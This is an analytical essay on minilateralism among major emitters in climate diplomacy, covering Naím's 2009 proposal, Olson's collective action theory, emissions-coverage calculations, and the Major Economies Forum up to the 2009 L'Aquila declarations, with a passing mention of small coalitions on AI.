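# Major-emitter minilateralism in climate policy: the record since 2009 and what it suggests for small AI coalitions

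## The argument for the smallest effective group of states

Minilateralism means negotiating a global problem among a small, selected group of states instead of all of them. In climate policy the group usually consists of major emitters, the states (the European Union often counts as one) that release most of the world's greenhouse gases. The journalist Moisés Naím made the best-known case for this approach in *Minilateralism*, a short essay in the magazine Foreign Policy in June 2009. He argued that governments should stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and invite only the few whose actions matter most, which he put at about 20 for climate change. Since then the major emitters have met in their own forums and struck deals in pairs and small groups, which provides a record for judging the idea. That record also has some bearing on advanced AI, where a handful of states host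 most of the computing capacity and a small coalition looks attractive for much the same reasons.

### Why climate negotiations are hard

A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cut, but everybody benefits from the slightly more stable climate. Economists call such a benefit a public good because one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the example of drivers who could each pay a little extra for a cleaner car. All of them would be better off if they all paid, but no single driver's payment makes a noticeable difference to the air, so each has a reason to free ride, or enjoy the benefit of others' efforts without contributing. Within a country, the government can end free riding by making everyone pay, but no government has that power over states.

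Instead, states have the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose nearly 200 parties meet at yearly conferences called COPs. The parties never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters, so they decide by consensus. Chairs have some latitude in judging consensus, and in 2010 the Mexican president of the Cancún conference declared one over Bolivia's objection. But a few determined objectors, or one very large one, can block a text.

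The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, but only for developed countries, which accepted limits averaging about 5 percent below their 1990 emissions for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries accepted none, on the ground that rich countries had caused most of the warming and could better afford to act. By 2009 neither of the two largest emitters was bound by the limits, because China counted as a developing country and the United States had never ratified the protocol. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any such treaty without commitments from developing countries.

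The Paris Agreement of 2015, six years after Naím's essay, dropped the split in targets. Each party now sets its own national climate pledge (NDC) and must submit a new one every five years. It must report on its progress, but the treaty does not oblige it to hit the target. Naím was writing about a system in which governments were trying to agree on who would cut how much. Under Paris, no party has to accept another's number, so a small group of large states can help more by raising its members' own pledges than by settling a dispute over shares.

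### Naím's essay, step by step

Naím starts with a list of failures. By his account, the last successful global trade deal came in 1994, when 123 countries agreed to create the World Trade Organization. The last significant agreement on nuclear proliferation came in 1995, when 185 countries extended the existing treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had since shown that they had nuclear weapons. Some 184 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States had not, and many signatories had missed their targets. The most recent success he could find was the UN Millennium Declaration of 2000, which 192 nations signed, but he did not expect the world to reach its eight development goals by 2015. He concludes that the need for cooperation had soared since the early 1990s, but large negotiations no longer produced it.

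The list is better evidence that large negotiations fail than that smaller ones would succeed. It contains no case in which a small group succeeded where a large one had failed, so it doesn't show whether 20 states would have done any better on the same subjects. He cites India, Pakistan and North Korea as evidence that nuclear talks had broken down, but all three would presumably have seats in the smaller nuclear group he proposes. The Kyoto item was premature, because the period for measuring compliance with the protocol still had more than three years to run.

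He proposes negotiating each problem among the "smallest possible number of countries" that can have the "largest possible impact" on it. He calls this the magic number and gives one for each of five problems.

| Problem | Magic number | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 20 (the Group of Twenty, or G20) | 85 percent of the world economy |
| Climate change | About 20 | The top polluters, with 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions |
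| Nuclear proliferation | 21 | Recognised and de facto nuclear states, plus several other powers with a stake |
| African poverty | About 12 | The major donors and the sub-Saharan countries most in need |
| HIV/AIDS | 19 | Countries with nearly two thirds of AIDS-related deaths |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The climate group consists of the states that cause the harm, the trade group of the largest economies, and the HIV/AIDS group of the countries where people are dying, which are mostly not the countries that could pay for treatment. "Impact" covers all of these criteria, so a reader who wanted to compute the magic number for a sixth problem would not know which data to use.

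The definition also sets no threshold. Inviting every state would have the largest possible impact, and the smallest possible number is one, so somebody has to decide how much coverage (the share of world emissions that lies within the group) is enough. Naím gives 75 percent for climate without explaining why. In a later Financial Times article, *The G20 is a Sad Sign of Our Uncooperative World*, Naím (2013) asked instead for the smallest number of states able to bring about a major change in how the world handles an issue, which at least implies a threshold. His example was now the 10 largest polluters, half the earlier number, and he did not explain the change.

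Naím's essay ends with the condition that small deals should stay open to every outsider "willing to play by the rules" of the original group. He expects many countries to join and sees the small deal as a foundation for wider ones. This condition is his main answer to the charge of exclusion, but countries that join later must accept rules they had no part in writing. This is what attracts some founders. Stewart Patrick (2015), in *The New “New Multilateralism”*, describes how the United States and a few like-minded countries set up the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. Others could join if they endorsed the founders' norms and priorities. Because the founders set these terms first, the mandate was more likely to survive as membership grew.

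### Where the idea comes from

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the standard statement of the idea that small groups cooperate better. Olson argues that a member who contributes a little more to a public good gets back only a fraction of the benefit, so each member stops contributing well before the group has as much of the good as it would want. That fraction tends to shrink as the group grows, so larger groups fall further short.

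Olson then sorts groups into three types. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the good that it would provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough that members notice whether others contribute, and cooperation may or may not come about. In a "latent" group, no one notices a missing contribution, and the good is not provided unless members face a separate reward or punishment that depends on their own conduct. Writers on climate have since developed the idea of a separate reward into that of a club benefit, which a group can give its members and withhold from outsiders.

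Olson expects even small groups to provide too little of a collective good. He finds in them a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", in which the largest member contributes a disproportionate share and the smaller ones, who already receive plenty without contributing, see no reason to add more. His evidence that small groups do better than large ones is modest. He cites a study of a large bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. Colleagues with a common employer differ from sovereign states, and a bank may simply give decisions to small committees and consultations to large ones.

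A more basic difficulty in applying Olson to climate negotiations is that his "group" includes everyone who shares an interest in the good, whether or not they attend any meeting. For climate change, that is every state on earth. Excluding 175 of them from a meeting doesn't make the group smaller, because they still benefit from whatever the other 20 achieve. Olson also observes that associations supplying this kind of good nearly always welcome new members, who share the cost without reducing the benefit. This supports Naím's openness to new members more than his preference for few participants.

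The word "minilateralism" is older than Naím's essay. Patrick credits it to the political scientist Miles Kahler, in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), and credits Naím with making it popular. Kahler wrote about the order that the United States built after 1945, which in principle let weak and poor states in on fairly easy terms. He defined minilateralism as governance "through great power collaboration". The trade talks of that era are an example. According to Risto Penttilä's *Multilateralism light*, published a month after Naím's essay, a small inner group first reached consensus, its members then tried to win over other states, and a general agreement followed after much bargaining. For years the most important inner group was the "quad" of the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada. Kahler also considered the environment, and his notes cite James Sebenius,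 who in 1991, before the UNFCCC existed, had written about building a winning coalition to control global warming.

Theorists after Olson replaced his raw head count, *n*, with a more useful number, *k*. Of the *n* states that would benefit from a good, some smaller set may gain enough to come out ahead even if they bear the whole cost and the others free-ride. The smallest such set is the k-group, and *k* is its size. If *k* is 3, it matters little whether *n* is 30 or 200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the *k* members still face a collective action problem among themselves, because each would prefer that the others did the work. They also cannot punish outsiders by withholding the good without depriving themselves of it.

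The k-group is easy to confuse with the magic number, but a state belongs in a k-group because it would gain from a deal, whereas Naím's 20 are included because they are large emitters.

### Few emitters, easy agreement

Naím argues that a few states cause most of the problem and that a small group of states can agree more easily than a large one. Emissions data supported the first claim as of 2009. The second needs a separate argument, which the essay hardly gives.

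Robert Falkner's *A minilateral solution for global climate change* (2015) sets out the argument for small groups before criticising it. With fewer parties, negotiators have fewer national circumstances to accommodate and fewer side deals to strike, and they can trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another more precisely. They also have less reason to play to an audience when they meet in private. Simple arithmetic also favours small groups. If each state had an independent 5 percent chance of blocking a text, 20 states would all accept it about 36 percent of the time, and 195 states about once in 22,000 attempts.

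That arithmetic assumes that large and small states are equally likely to object. If the determined objectors are large emitters, excluding small states removes none of them.

A small example shows how far the two claims can diverge. Suppose the world emits 100 units a year. States A, B and C emit 25 units each, and a hundred small states together emit the other 25. A, B and C therefore account for 75 percent of emissions, the same share as Naím's 20. They consider a deal under which each cuts 5 units, for a total of 15. Suppose each unit costs $20 billion to cut, so each member pays $100 billion, and each unit cut, by any state, spares A, B and C a combined $24 billion in climate damage. Together they would gain $360 billion and spend $300 billion, so the deal is worth making for the three as a whole, even before counting the benefit to other states.

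If climate damage is spread evenly, each of the three countries saves 8 per unit of emissions cut. If it is spread unevenly, A and B save 11 each, and C, a cold country that exports oil, saves only 2.

| State | Emissions | Cost of its cut | Benefit and net gain, even world | Benefit and net gain, uneven world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 100 | 120, net +20 | 165, net +65 |
| B | 25 | 100 | 120, net +20 | 165, net +65 |
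| C | 25 | 100 | 120, net +20 | 30, net −70 |

In the even world the three states are a k-group. Each gains 20 if all three act, but no two can gain without the third, since a pair acting alone would pay 100 each for a benefit of 80 each. Each state is still tempted to stay out, because it would collect 80 for nothing if the other two went ahead. But those two would lose by going ahead, and if everyone knows that, the deal may hold.

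In the uneven world C refuses, even though coverage and the number of seats are the same as before. A and B can still act as a pair and gain 10 each, but coverage then falls to 50 percent and C gains 20 without acting. They could also pay C to join. C would want at least 90, which is 70 to cover its loss plus the 20 it gets by staying out. If A and B paid 45 each, they would keep 20 each, which is better than acting as a pair. A bargain is therefore possible, but it requires two governments to send large sums to a third that may be their economic competitor, and limiting the group to three does not make those payments more popular at home.

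The emissions figures are the same in both scenarios, so predicting whether the states will reach a deal requires knowing what each would gain and give up. Falkner's critique of minilateralism also centres on how these interests diverge.

### From twenty members down to two

If weight in the problem settled the matter, advocates of small groups would at least agree on how small. They do not. Falkner's survey of the proposals runs as follows:

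- About 20 members: Naím, and several writers who looked to the G20 or a group of similar size.
- Twelve to 20: the political scientist David Victor, who in 2009 also pointed to the 17-member Major Economies Forum (MEF), the US-convened forum on energy and climate.
- Eight: Todd Stern and William Antholis, who in 2007 proposed an "E8" modelled on the G8 summits, and the former British diplomat Anthony Brenton, with his eight "climate great powers".
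- Seven, six and four: respectively Jon Hovi and colleagues, the sociologist Anthony Giddens, and Antholis again, this time with Strobe Talbott.
- Two: the United States and China, an option that appears in several of these discussions.

Part of the spread comes from different ideas of what makes a state relevant. Falkner ranks the powers, with the European Union as one, by emissions, economic output and population. Five are in the top ten on all three lists: China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and India. Adding those on two lists (Japan, Canada and Brazil) brings the total to eight, and adding those on just one brings it to 17. Each total is defensible, depending on how strict one is. The MEF also has 17 members, but Falkner's 17 differ in including Iran, Nigeria and Bangladesh.

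The rest of the spread comes from the groups' different purposes. A group that only needs frank discussion can be larger than one that must settle a text line by line. Penttilä suggests that a group meant to manage world affairs in general must include every power that could wreck the system by changing its policies. The G8 already failed this test by 2009 because China was not a member. Some writers drop weight as a criterion. A coalition of the willing consists of states that are ready to act, whatever their share of emissions, which in the uneven world above means A and B without C. Such a group agrees more easily because it leaves out the states that would refuse, but it covers a smaller share of emissions.

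Several of these proposals predate the essay in which Naím gave the idea a name and a slogan, and diplomats were already putting it into practice. European governments put climate change on the G8's agenda in 2005 and again in 2007. The administration of George W. Bush, which rejected Kyoto, preferred a group of its own, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. The administration also convened the Major Economies Meetings, talks among the largest emitters, in 2007 and 2008. By the time the essay appeared, Barack Obama's administration had relaunched those talks as the MEF, and its climate envoy was Todd Stern of the E8 proposal.

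### The first objections

Replies came within days, many on Foreign Policy's own website. The international law blog Opinio Juris collected them in *Debating “Minilateralism”* and added its own. The political risk analyst Ian Bremmer raised what now looks like the most telling point. He argued that no group can deal with the biggest problems without China, India, Russia and Brazil, but that some of these newer powers disagree fundamentally with the established ones and focus more on domestic politics than on managing world affairs. Stephen Walt similarly argued that small groups achieve little unless the great powers agree among themselves.

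The invasion of Iraq had made "coalition of the willing" sound like a term for one state's decision that others had joined. David Rothkopf defended minilateral groups against that comparison by proposing to think of them as coalitions of the influential. Opinio Juris was not persuaded that this settled anything. A group's influence may determine whether it can get its way, but people were asking whether it had any right to.

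For lawyers, that question is partly technical, because the members of a small group have usually signed larger treaties, and a deal among them may break the rules of one. Falkner gives the example of later proposals for a climate club with tariffs on imports from non-members, which could well violate World Trade Organization rules. The Opinio Juris post also doubted that small deals always grow into large ones, as Naím hoped they would. Small trade groups might harden into rival blocs and make a global agreement less likely. Naím could reply that he wants the smallest group able to solve a global problem, not small groups in general, but that leaves open how to determine the right number of states and which ones to include. Overall, the post agreed with him more than it disagreed.

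In 2009 Naím predicted that uninvited countries would call minilateralism undemocratic, but wrote that its defects were small compared with the stalemate. The Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead* (2013) reports that critics also called it unethical. The complaint is especially strong in climate policy, because many of the countries that warming threatens most emit very little and would not be on any list of top polluters. In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations*, Eckersley (2012) contrasted this "exclusive minilateralism" with inclusive multilateralism, and favoured a small council that would seat the most vulnerable countries alongside the most capable and the most responsible. By 2013 Naím had softened his position. He wrote that the excluded "surely have a point", though he still thought their exclusion a better problem to have than the catastrophes that inaction would bring.

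## How many states it takes to cover most emissions, and how that has changed

Naím credited his climate group of about 20 polluters with 75 percent of emissions, but he did not show the calculation. It takes only a list of emitters. Rank them from largest to smallest, add up their emissions in that order, and stop when the sum reaches the chosen share of the world total. The emitters counted by then form the minimal coalition. In symbols, let e₁ be the yearly emissions of the largest emitter, e₂ those of the second largest, and E the world total. The minimal coalition for a share T then has the smallest k members for which

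e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ ≥ T × E

No smaller group can reach that share. The calculation ignores what each member would gain from a deal, so a minimal coalition need not be a k-group, meaning a group whose members would gain from cooperating even if no one else joined.

### The count in 1990, 2009 and 2024

The *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, gives every country's yearly carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from fossil sources up to 2024. In 2024, China emitted 33.1 percent of the world total, the United States 11.7 percent and India 8.0 percent, for a combined 52.8 percent. Adding the EU, Russia, Japan, Iran, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Canada makes 11 members and brings the total to 75.2 percent. Passing 80 percent takes five more: Brazil, Mexico, Turkey, South Africa and Vietnam.

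| Share of world fossil CO2 | 1990 | 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, EU as one | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 75 percent, EU as one | 9 | about 11 | 11 |
| 80 percent, EU as one | 13 | about 15 | 16 |
| 50 percent, EU countries separately | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 75 percent, EU countries separately | 18 | about 17 | 15 |
| 80 percent, EU countries separately | 23 | about 22 | 21 |

All three columns use the EU's present 27 members and count the United Kingdom separately, although it belonged to the EU in 1990 and 2009. Including it in the EU for those years would lower most of their figures in the first three rows by one.

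The 2009 column is the least exact. EDGAR's country table skips that year, so the figures come from an older, rounded edition of the same database, published in *Trends in Global CO2 emissions* (2016) by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. For 2015, which both editions cover, the older one puts Canada at 0.68 billion tonnes and the newer one at 0.57, so a 2009 count could easily be off by one or two countries. IEA's *CO2 Emissions from Fuel Combustion* (2011), an independent estimate, gives a similar result. It attributes two thirds of the 2009 total to ten countries, and the ten largest in PBL's list, with EU countries separate, had 66 percent. The IEA also warned that the financial crisis had distorted that year's emissions. They fell by 6.5 percent in developed countries and rose by 3.3 percent in developing ones, so the United States and Europe have slightly smaller shares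 than they would have had in a normal year.

Since 1990, the smallest coalition that covers 75 percent of emissions has grown from nine members to 11 if the EU counts as one member, but shrunk from 18 to 15 if EU countries are counted separately. The EU's emissions fell by more than a third over the period, so France, Poland and Spain dropped out of the coalition, while Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey came in. Naím's "about 20" is close to the 2009 count with EU countries separate. If the EU counts as one member, his group is almost twice as large as needed to cover 75 percent.

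The breakup of the Soviet Union also affects the 1990 count, because EDGAR lists its republics separately even for that year, with Ukraine ranked sixth. If the Soviet Union counts as the single state it then was, the 1990 figures that treat the EU as one emitter fall to three, seven and nine.

The number of members needed rises quickly at higher thresholds. In 2024, three emitters covered half the total, but it took 11 to cover 75 percent, 16 to cover 80 percent and 31 to cover 90 percent. Some of these counts depend on very small amounts of emissions. The 15 largest emitters reached 79.94 percent in 2024, and adding Hong Kong, which EDGAR lists separately, to China's total would have put them over 80. A difference of one between two cells of the table therefore means very little.

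### How the accounting changes the answer

| Accounting choice, latest data | 50 percent | 75 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2, EU as one | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| The same, EU countries separately | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| The same, EU as one, without international shipping and aviation | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| All greenhouse gases except from land use, EU as one | 4 | at least 13 | at least 15 |

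International shipping and aviation produced 3.3 percent of fossil CO2 in 2024. EDGAR includes them in the world total but assigns them to no country, so a coalition of every state would cover only 96.7 percent. Excluding them from the total cuts the number of states needed to cover 80 percent from 16 to 13, because the states at that point in the ranking contribute little more than 1 percent each.

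Counting all greenhouse gases spreads emissions across more countries, since methane and nitrous oxide come largely from farming, which every country has. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026), citing EDGAR's 2026 edition, gives China 29.5 percent of emissions, the United States 11.1 and India 8.3. Together they emit just under half, so reaching a majority also takes the EU, with 5.8 percent. In 2024, the eight largest emitters produced 66.2 percent, according to a chart from EDGAR's previous edition reproduced by EU Reporter. The smallest of the eight had about 2 percent, and no emitter ranked below it can have more, so reaching 75 percent would take at least five more members.

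Estimates of emissions from land use, mainly deforestation, vary widely. According to Argus Media, EDGAR's world total for 2025 was 54.1 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that expresses all gases by their warming effect) without land use and 55 billion with it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the 2025 total at 58.4 billion with land use included, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). For CO2 alone, *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary of a yearly scientific assessment by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2026 and another 5.1 billion from land-use change. EDGAR's land-use figure is much smaller, about 0.9 billion tonnes, and is net of the carbon that forests absorb. Deforestation alone released 3.7 billion tonnes. Inventories also differ in how much of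 the absorption they attribute to human management.

Adding 5.1 billion tonnes from land clearing to EDGAR's total for 2024 would put the share of the 11 members of the 75 percent coalition between 67 and 78 percent, depending on how much of the clearing happened on their land. Brazil and Indonesia would certainly account for a larger share of emissions, as would the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which emits only 0.02 percent of fossil CO2 but loses a great deal of forest.

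All of these figures assign emissions to the country where they occur. Consumption accounting assigns them to the country where people use the goods, which moves emissions from exporters of manufactured goods such as China to importers such as the United States and the EU. If, for illustration, it moved a tenth of China's 2024 emissions to those two, China's share would fall from 33.1 to 29.8 percent, but a coalition containing all three would cover the same share as before. Coverage changes only when goods cross the group's border, and within the group the method mostly affects the argument over who should pay.

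Counting cumulative emissions has a similar effect. Adding up PBL's yearly figures from 1990 to 2015 puts China and the United States almost level, at about 20 and 19 percent of the total. In 2015 alone their shares were 30 and 14 percent. By either measure, it takes three emitters (China, the United States and the EU) to reach half of the total. An earlier starting date would raise the shares of the United States and Europe, which industrialised first.

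For a group that aims to cut emissions, yearly territorial emissions are the natural measure, because a government can regulate the power stations within its borders but cannot undo past emissions. Cumulative and consumption-based figures are more relevant to fairness. States can agree to choose members by their yearly territorial emissions and still disagree about which measure should be used to set the size of each member's cut.

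### What the drift did to fixed memberships

| Share of world fossil CO2, percent | 1990 | 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.7 | 26 | 33.1 |
| United States | 22.0 | 16 | 11.7 |
| India | 2.7 | 6 | 8.0 |
| EU (27 members) | 16.8 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Russia | 10.8 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Iran | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The combined US and EU share of global emissions fell from 39 percent in 1990 to 18 percent in 2024, while the combined share of China and India rose from 13 percent to 41 percent. China alone now emits more than the next four emitters combined.

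A group fixed in 1990 would have lost coverage. The nine members of that year's 75 percent coalition included Ukraine, whose emissions have since fallen by 85 percent. Together, the nine covered 76 percent of world emissions in 1990 and 69 percent in 2024. About half of the loss occurred because they were no longer the nine largest emitters, which covered 72 percent in 2024. The rest occurred because emissions spread to more countries and to shipping and aviation.

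The coverage of the MEF, founded in 2009, has held up better. Its 17 members count as 14 emitters, because France, Germany and Italy have their own seats alongside the EU's. These 14 produced about 79 percent of fossil CO2 emissions in 2009 and 77 percent in 2024. China and India were members from the start, and their growth made up for most of the decline in the American and European shares. The members' individual shares therefore changed far more than their combined share.

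Still, the MEF's membership matches the ranking of emitters less closely than it did in 2009. That year, replacing Brazil with Iran would have made it the group of its size that covered the most emissions. By 2024, that would have taken three changes, with Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey replacing South Africa, Australia and the United Kingdom. Those changes would add only about two percentage points of coverage, and they would probably make agreement harder, because Iran and Saudi Arabia depend on oil and gas exports, like state C in the earlier example.

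The G20 already includes Saudi Arabia and Turkey, though not Iran. It accounted for 82 percent of fossil CO2 emissions in 2009 and 80 percent in 2024. Its share is lower on UNEP's broader count. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) puts it at 77 percent without the African Union, and NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of UNEP's report puts it at three quarters.

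The change in emission shares also affects which emitters a coalition can do without. No coalition can reach 75 percent of emissions without an emitter that produces more than 25 percent. No emitter was that large in 1990, but China was by 2009, and today all other emitters together account for only 67 percent. A coalition could in principle still reach 75 percent without the United States, but in 2024 it would need 23 members instead of 11, including Egypt, Kazakhstan and Iraq. This case is currently relevant because the United States has formally withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, according to NDTV.

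### Coverage today and growth tomorrow

A group's share of current emissions can differ considerably from its share of the increase. Between 2015 and 2024, annual world fossil CO2 emissions rose by 3.3 billion tonnes. The MEF's members accounted for 65 percent of that rise, compared with 78 percent of emissions in 2015. China added 2.4 billion tonnes and India 0.9 billion, while the other members together cut 1.1 billion. The remaining 35 percent of the rise came from countries outside the forum and from shipping and aviation.

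Vietnam shows how quickly a country outside a small group can become a large emitter. It emitted 21 million tonnes of fossil CO2 in 1990, 201 million in 2015 and 431 million in 2024, which is more than Australia or the United Kingdom. PBL's 2016 table listed eight large emitters outside the G20 separately, but still counted Vietnam among the 186 "remaining countries". New power stations and steelworks run for decades, so a country's emissions are easiest to influence before it builds them, when its share is still too small for it to be included in the group. Members' own policies can also raise emissions elsewhere, if strict rules at home drive heavy industry to countries outside the group.

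Forecasting where growth will come from is harder than ranking today's emitters. In the 2000s the source was plainly China, whose rise pushed the growth of world fossil emissions to around 3 percent a year, according to Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025). World growth has averaged 0.8 percent over the last decade. CSIRO's summary projects a fall of 0.9 percent for China in 2026 and a rise of 4.4 percent for India, where growth has averaged 3.5 percent a year. If India's emissions kept growing at that average rate and American emissions stayed level, India would overtake the United States around 2035. But expected growth would have been a poor guide to choosing members in 2025, when, NDTV reports, the United States had the largest increase in greenhouse gas emissions of any country, 133 million tonnes, and India's emissions fell slightly.

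Current shares are therefore the more dependable criterion, provided the group reapplies it periodically. A state that holds its seat because of its emissions loses that justification when other countries overtake it, and a larger emitter outside the group can fairly ask why it has no say. Adding members without removing any is diplomatically easy, but the group gradually loses the advantage of being small. The MEF would need to add seats for Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Vietnam and Malaysia, for a total of 22, to include every country that now emits more than the United Kingdom.

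A rule could determine membership in advance, for example by including every emitter with more than 1 percent of the world total. For fossil CO2, counting the EU as one member, this rule would have given 15 members in 1990 and 16 in 2024, with coverage above 80 percent in both years. Eleven would have remained members throughout. Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Australia and the United Kingdom would have left, and Iran, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Vietnam would have joined. Australia, at 0.97 percent in 2024, would have fallen below the threshold by less than the likely error in the data, so the rule would need some margin to stop countries near the threshold from joining and leaving every few years.

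## The Major Economies Forum, 2009 to 2016

A group much like the one Naím proposed was already meeting when he wrote. In September 2007, Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, hosted officials from 17 large economies in Washington for two days of talks on energy and climate. The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Chairman's Summary* (2007) notes that they expressed "a diversity of perspectives". These talks, called the Major Economies Meetings, led to a joint declaration in Toyako, Japan, in July 2008.

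Many outsiders distrusted the host. George W. Bush's administration, which had rejected Kyoto, convened the first meeting about two months before the UN conference in Bali, where governments were to open negotiations on a new agreement. The administration said the meetings would complement the UN process, but *Rising Powers in Global Climate Governance* (Happaerts and Bruyninckx 2013), a study from KU Leuven in Belgium, reports that others widely saw them as a strategy to undermine Kyoto. This suspicion had some basis. *Exclusive Minilateralism* (McGee 2011) points out that the United States and Australia were the two developed countries that opposed Kyoto's targets for most of the 2000s. Between 2005 and 2008, the two countries started or strongly backed three selective climate forums, including this one.

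The suspicion was also about the kind of agreement the forum might promote. The United States and several of the rising powers had long preferred "pledge and review" to binding targets like Kyoto's. Under pledge and review, each country chooses its own target and the others review its progress. A forum of the largest emitters was a natural place to advance that approach.

Barack Obama's administration kept the Bush administration's group of 17 members but changed its name. Obama's climate envoy, Todd Stern, said in a Georgetown University interview (*Todd Stern*, 2019) that the Bush administration's "brand on climate wasn't particularly good". But he had wanted such a group since his time in the Clinton White House. He thought governments could not develop their positions at the yearly COPs, which he called "a cacophony in a three-ring circus", and needed to "just quietly be able to talk"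 in a smaller setting. The White House (2009) announced the Major Economies Forum on 28 March 2009 with three purposes: candid dialogue, political leadership ahead of the Copenhagen conference that December, and joint clean-energy projects. Happaerts and Bruyninckx found that suspicion then eased. Since the membership had not changed, the improvement was presumably due more to the new host than to the group itself.

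### How the forum worked

The United States convened and chaired the forum. Global Energy Monitor's *Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate* names Michael Froman, a deputy national security adviser, as chair in 2009, with Stern leading the American side. Another deputy national security adviser, Caroline Atkinson, chaired the April 2015 meeting, according to Scoop's *U.S. To Host Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate*. Other members sometimes hosted meetings, including France, Mexico and Britain in 2009. Most governments sent a minister, but some sent the person who ran their climate diplomacy, who in Brazil's case was a senior foreign ministry official.

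Attendance also extended beyond the 17 members. The United Nations took part in 2009, and so did Denmark, because it would preside over the Copenhagen conference. In later years the forum often invited other countries and international organisations.

The forum had no permanent secretariat. Its members met in private, and the chair published a non-binding summary afterwards. According to the summary of the first session, in April 2009, participants agreed that the forum was "not an alternative" to the UN process (Major Economies Forum, 2009). Outsiders could learn little from these documents. The summary of the next session, the U.S. Department of State's *Second Preparatory Meeting of the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate* (2009), lists a peak year for emissions, mid-term targets and a 2050 goal among the subjects that participants "discussed", but does not record who favoured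 what. On finance, it reports "a convergence of views", but only that governance should be transparent, fair, effective and efficient, with balanced representation.

This vagueness lets a minister try out a concession in private and drop it if no other country offers anything in return. On the night the first session ended, Stern described the talks as "very candid" and reported "a lot of positive feeling and trust built up" in an internal email, *Major Economies Forum*, which the State Department released six years later (Stern 2015). He was writing to colleagues about their own government's initiative, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but he was not writing for the public.

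Stern counts six meetings in 2009, including one leaders' meeting. Happaerts and Bruyninckx count 16 in the forum's first four years. If they counted the same way, more than a third of the 16 meetings came before Copenhagen, and the pace then fell by more than half.

### L'Aquila, July 2009

The leaders met on 9 July 2009 in L'Aquila, Italy, during a summit of the G8 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada and Russia). Obama and Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister, chaired the session. The G8 had issued its own climate text the day before. All eight of its members also belonged to the forum, so comparing the two texts shows what happened when China, India and the others joined the negotiation.

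| Subject | G8, 8 July | Major Economies Forum, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | Acknowledged the broad scientific view that it should not exceed 2°C | Recognised the scientific view that it "ought not to exceed 2 degrees C" |
| World emissions by 2050 | A 50 percent cut | A goal for "substantially reducing" them, which members would try to identify before Copenhagen |
| Developed countries' emissions by 2050 | A joint cut of at least 80 percent, from "1990 or more recent years" | No figure |
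| Developed countries' emissions by 2020 | No figure | No figure |

The temperature limit survived. Ennis and Flynn (2009) reported for Reuters that the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada had adopted it for the first time that week, whereas the EU had done so in 1996. Press reports said that the G8 had agreed to limit warming to 2 degrees, and World Resources Institute's *A Slow Thaw in Climate Talks* (2009) called this a commitment. But the actual wording was weaker. According to the White House's *Meeting the International Clean Energy and Climate Change Challenges* (2009), the G8 acknowledged a scientific view, which is not the same as promising to act on it. The forum's text, the White House's *Declaration of the Leaders the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate* (2009), uses much the same wording.

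Officials removed the goal of halving world emissions by 2050 from the draft before the leaders met. Reuters' *Major Nations Drop Goal of Halving C02 by 2050* (2009) cites a source familiar with the talks, who said they broke down overnight because China and India opposed any mention of the goal.

At first sight the objection is puzzling, because the goal set no target for China or India. But as the World Resources Institute explained, a goal for the whole world combined with a goal for developed countries in effect caps everyone else. If developed countries produce a share s of world emissions and cut them by a fraction c, then halving the world total leaves developing countries with

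0.5 − s × (1 − c)

of the original total. Agence Europe's *EU speaks of beneficial but insufficient breakthrough by Major Economies Forum* (2009) put the most industrialised countries' share at 40 percent. With the G8's 80 percent cut, they would keep 8 units out of an original 100. Developing countries, which had been emitting 60, would have to fit into the remaining 42, a cut of 30 percent. Stern himself later said that a country growing by 9 or 10 percent a year could not make net reductions without throwing its economy "into an uproar".

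The cap also gets tighter if developed countries fall short. If they cut by 60 percent instead of 80, developing countries must cut by 43 percent to keep the world on course. There was reason to expect a shortfall, since the target was disputed even within the G8. Within hours of the G8 announcement, the Russian president's economic aide, Arkady Dvorkovich, told reporters that the 80 percent figure was "unacceptable and likely unattainable" for Russia, according to an Agence France-Presse dispatch reposted with Ennis and Flynn's report. He spoke of scenarios ranging from 20 to 60 percent.

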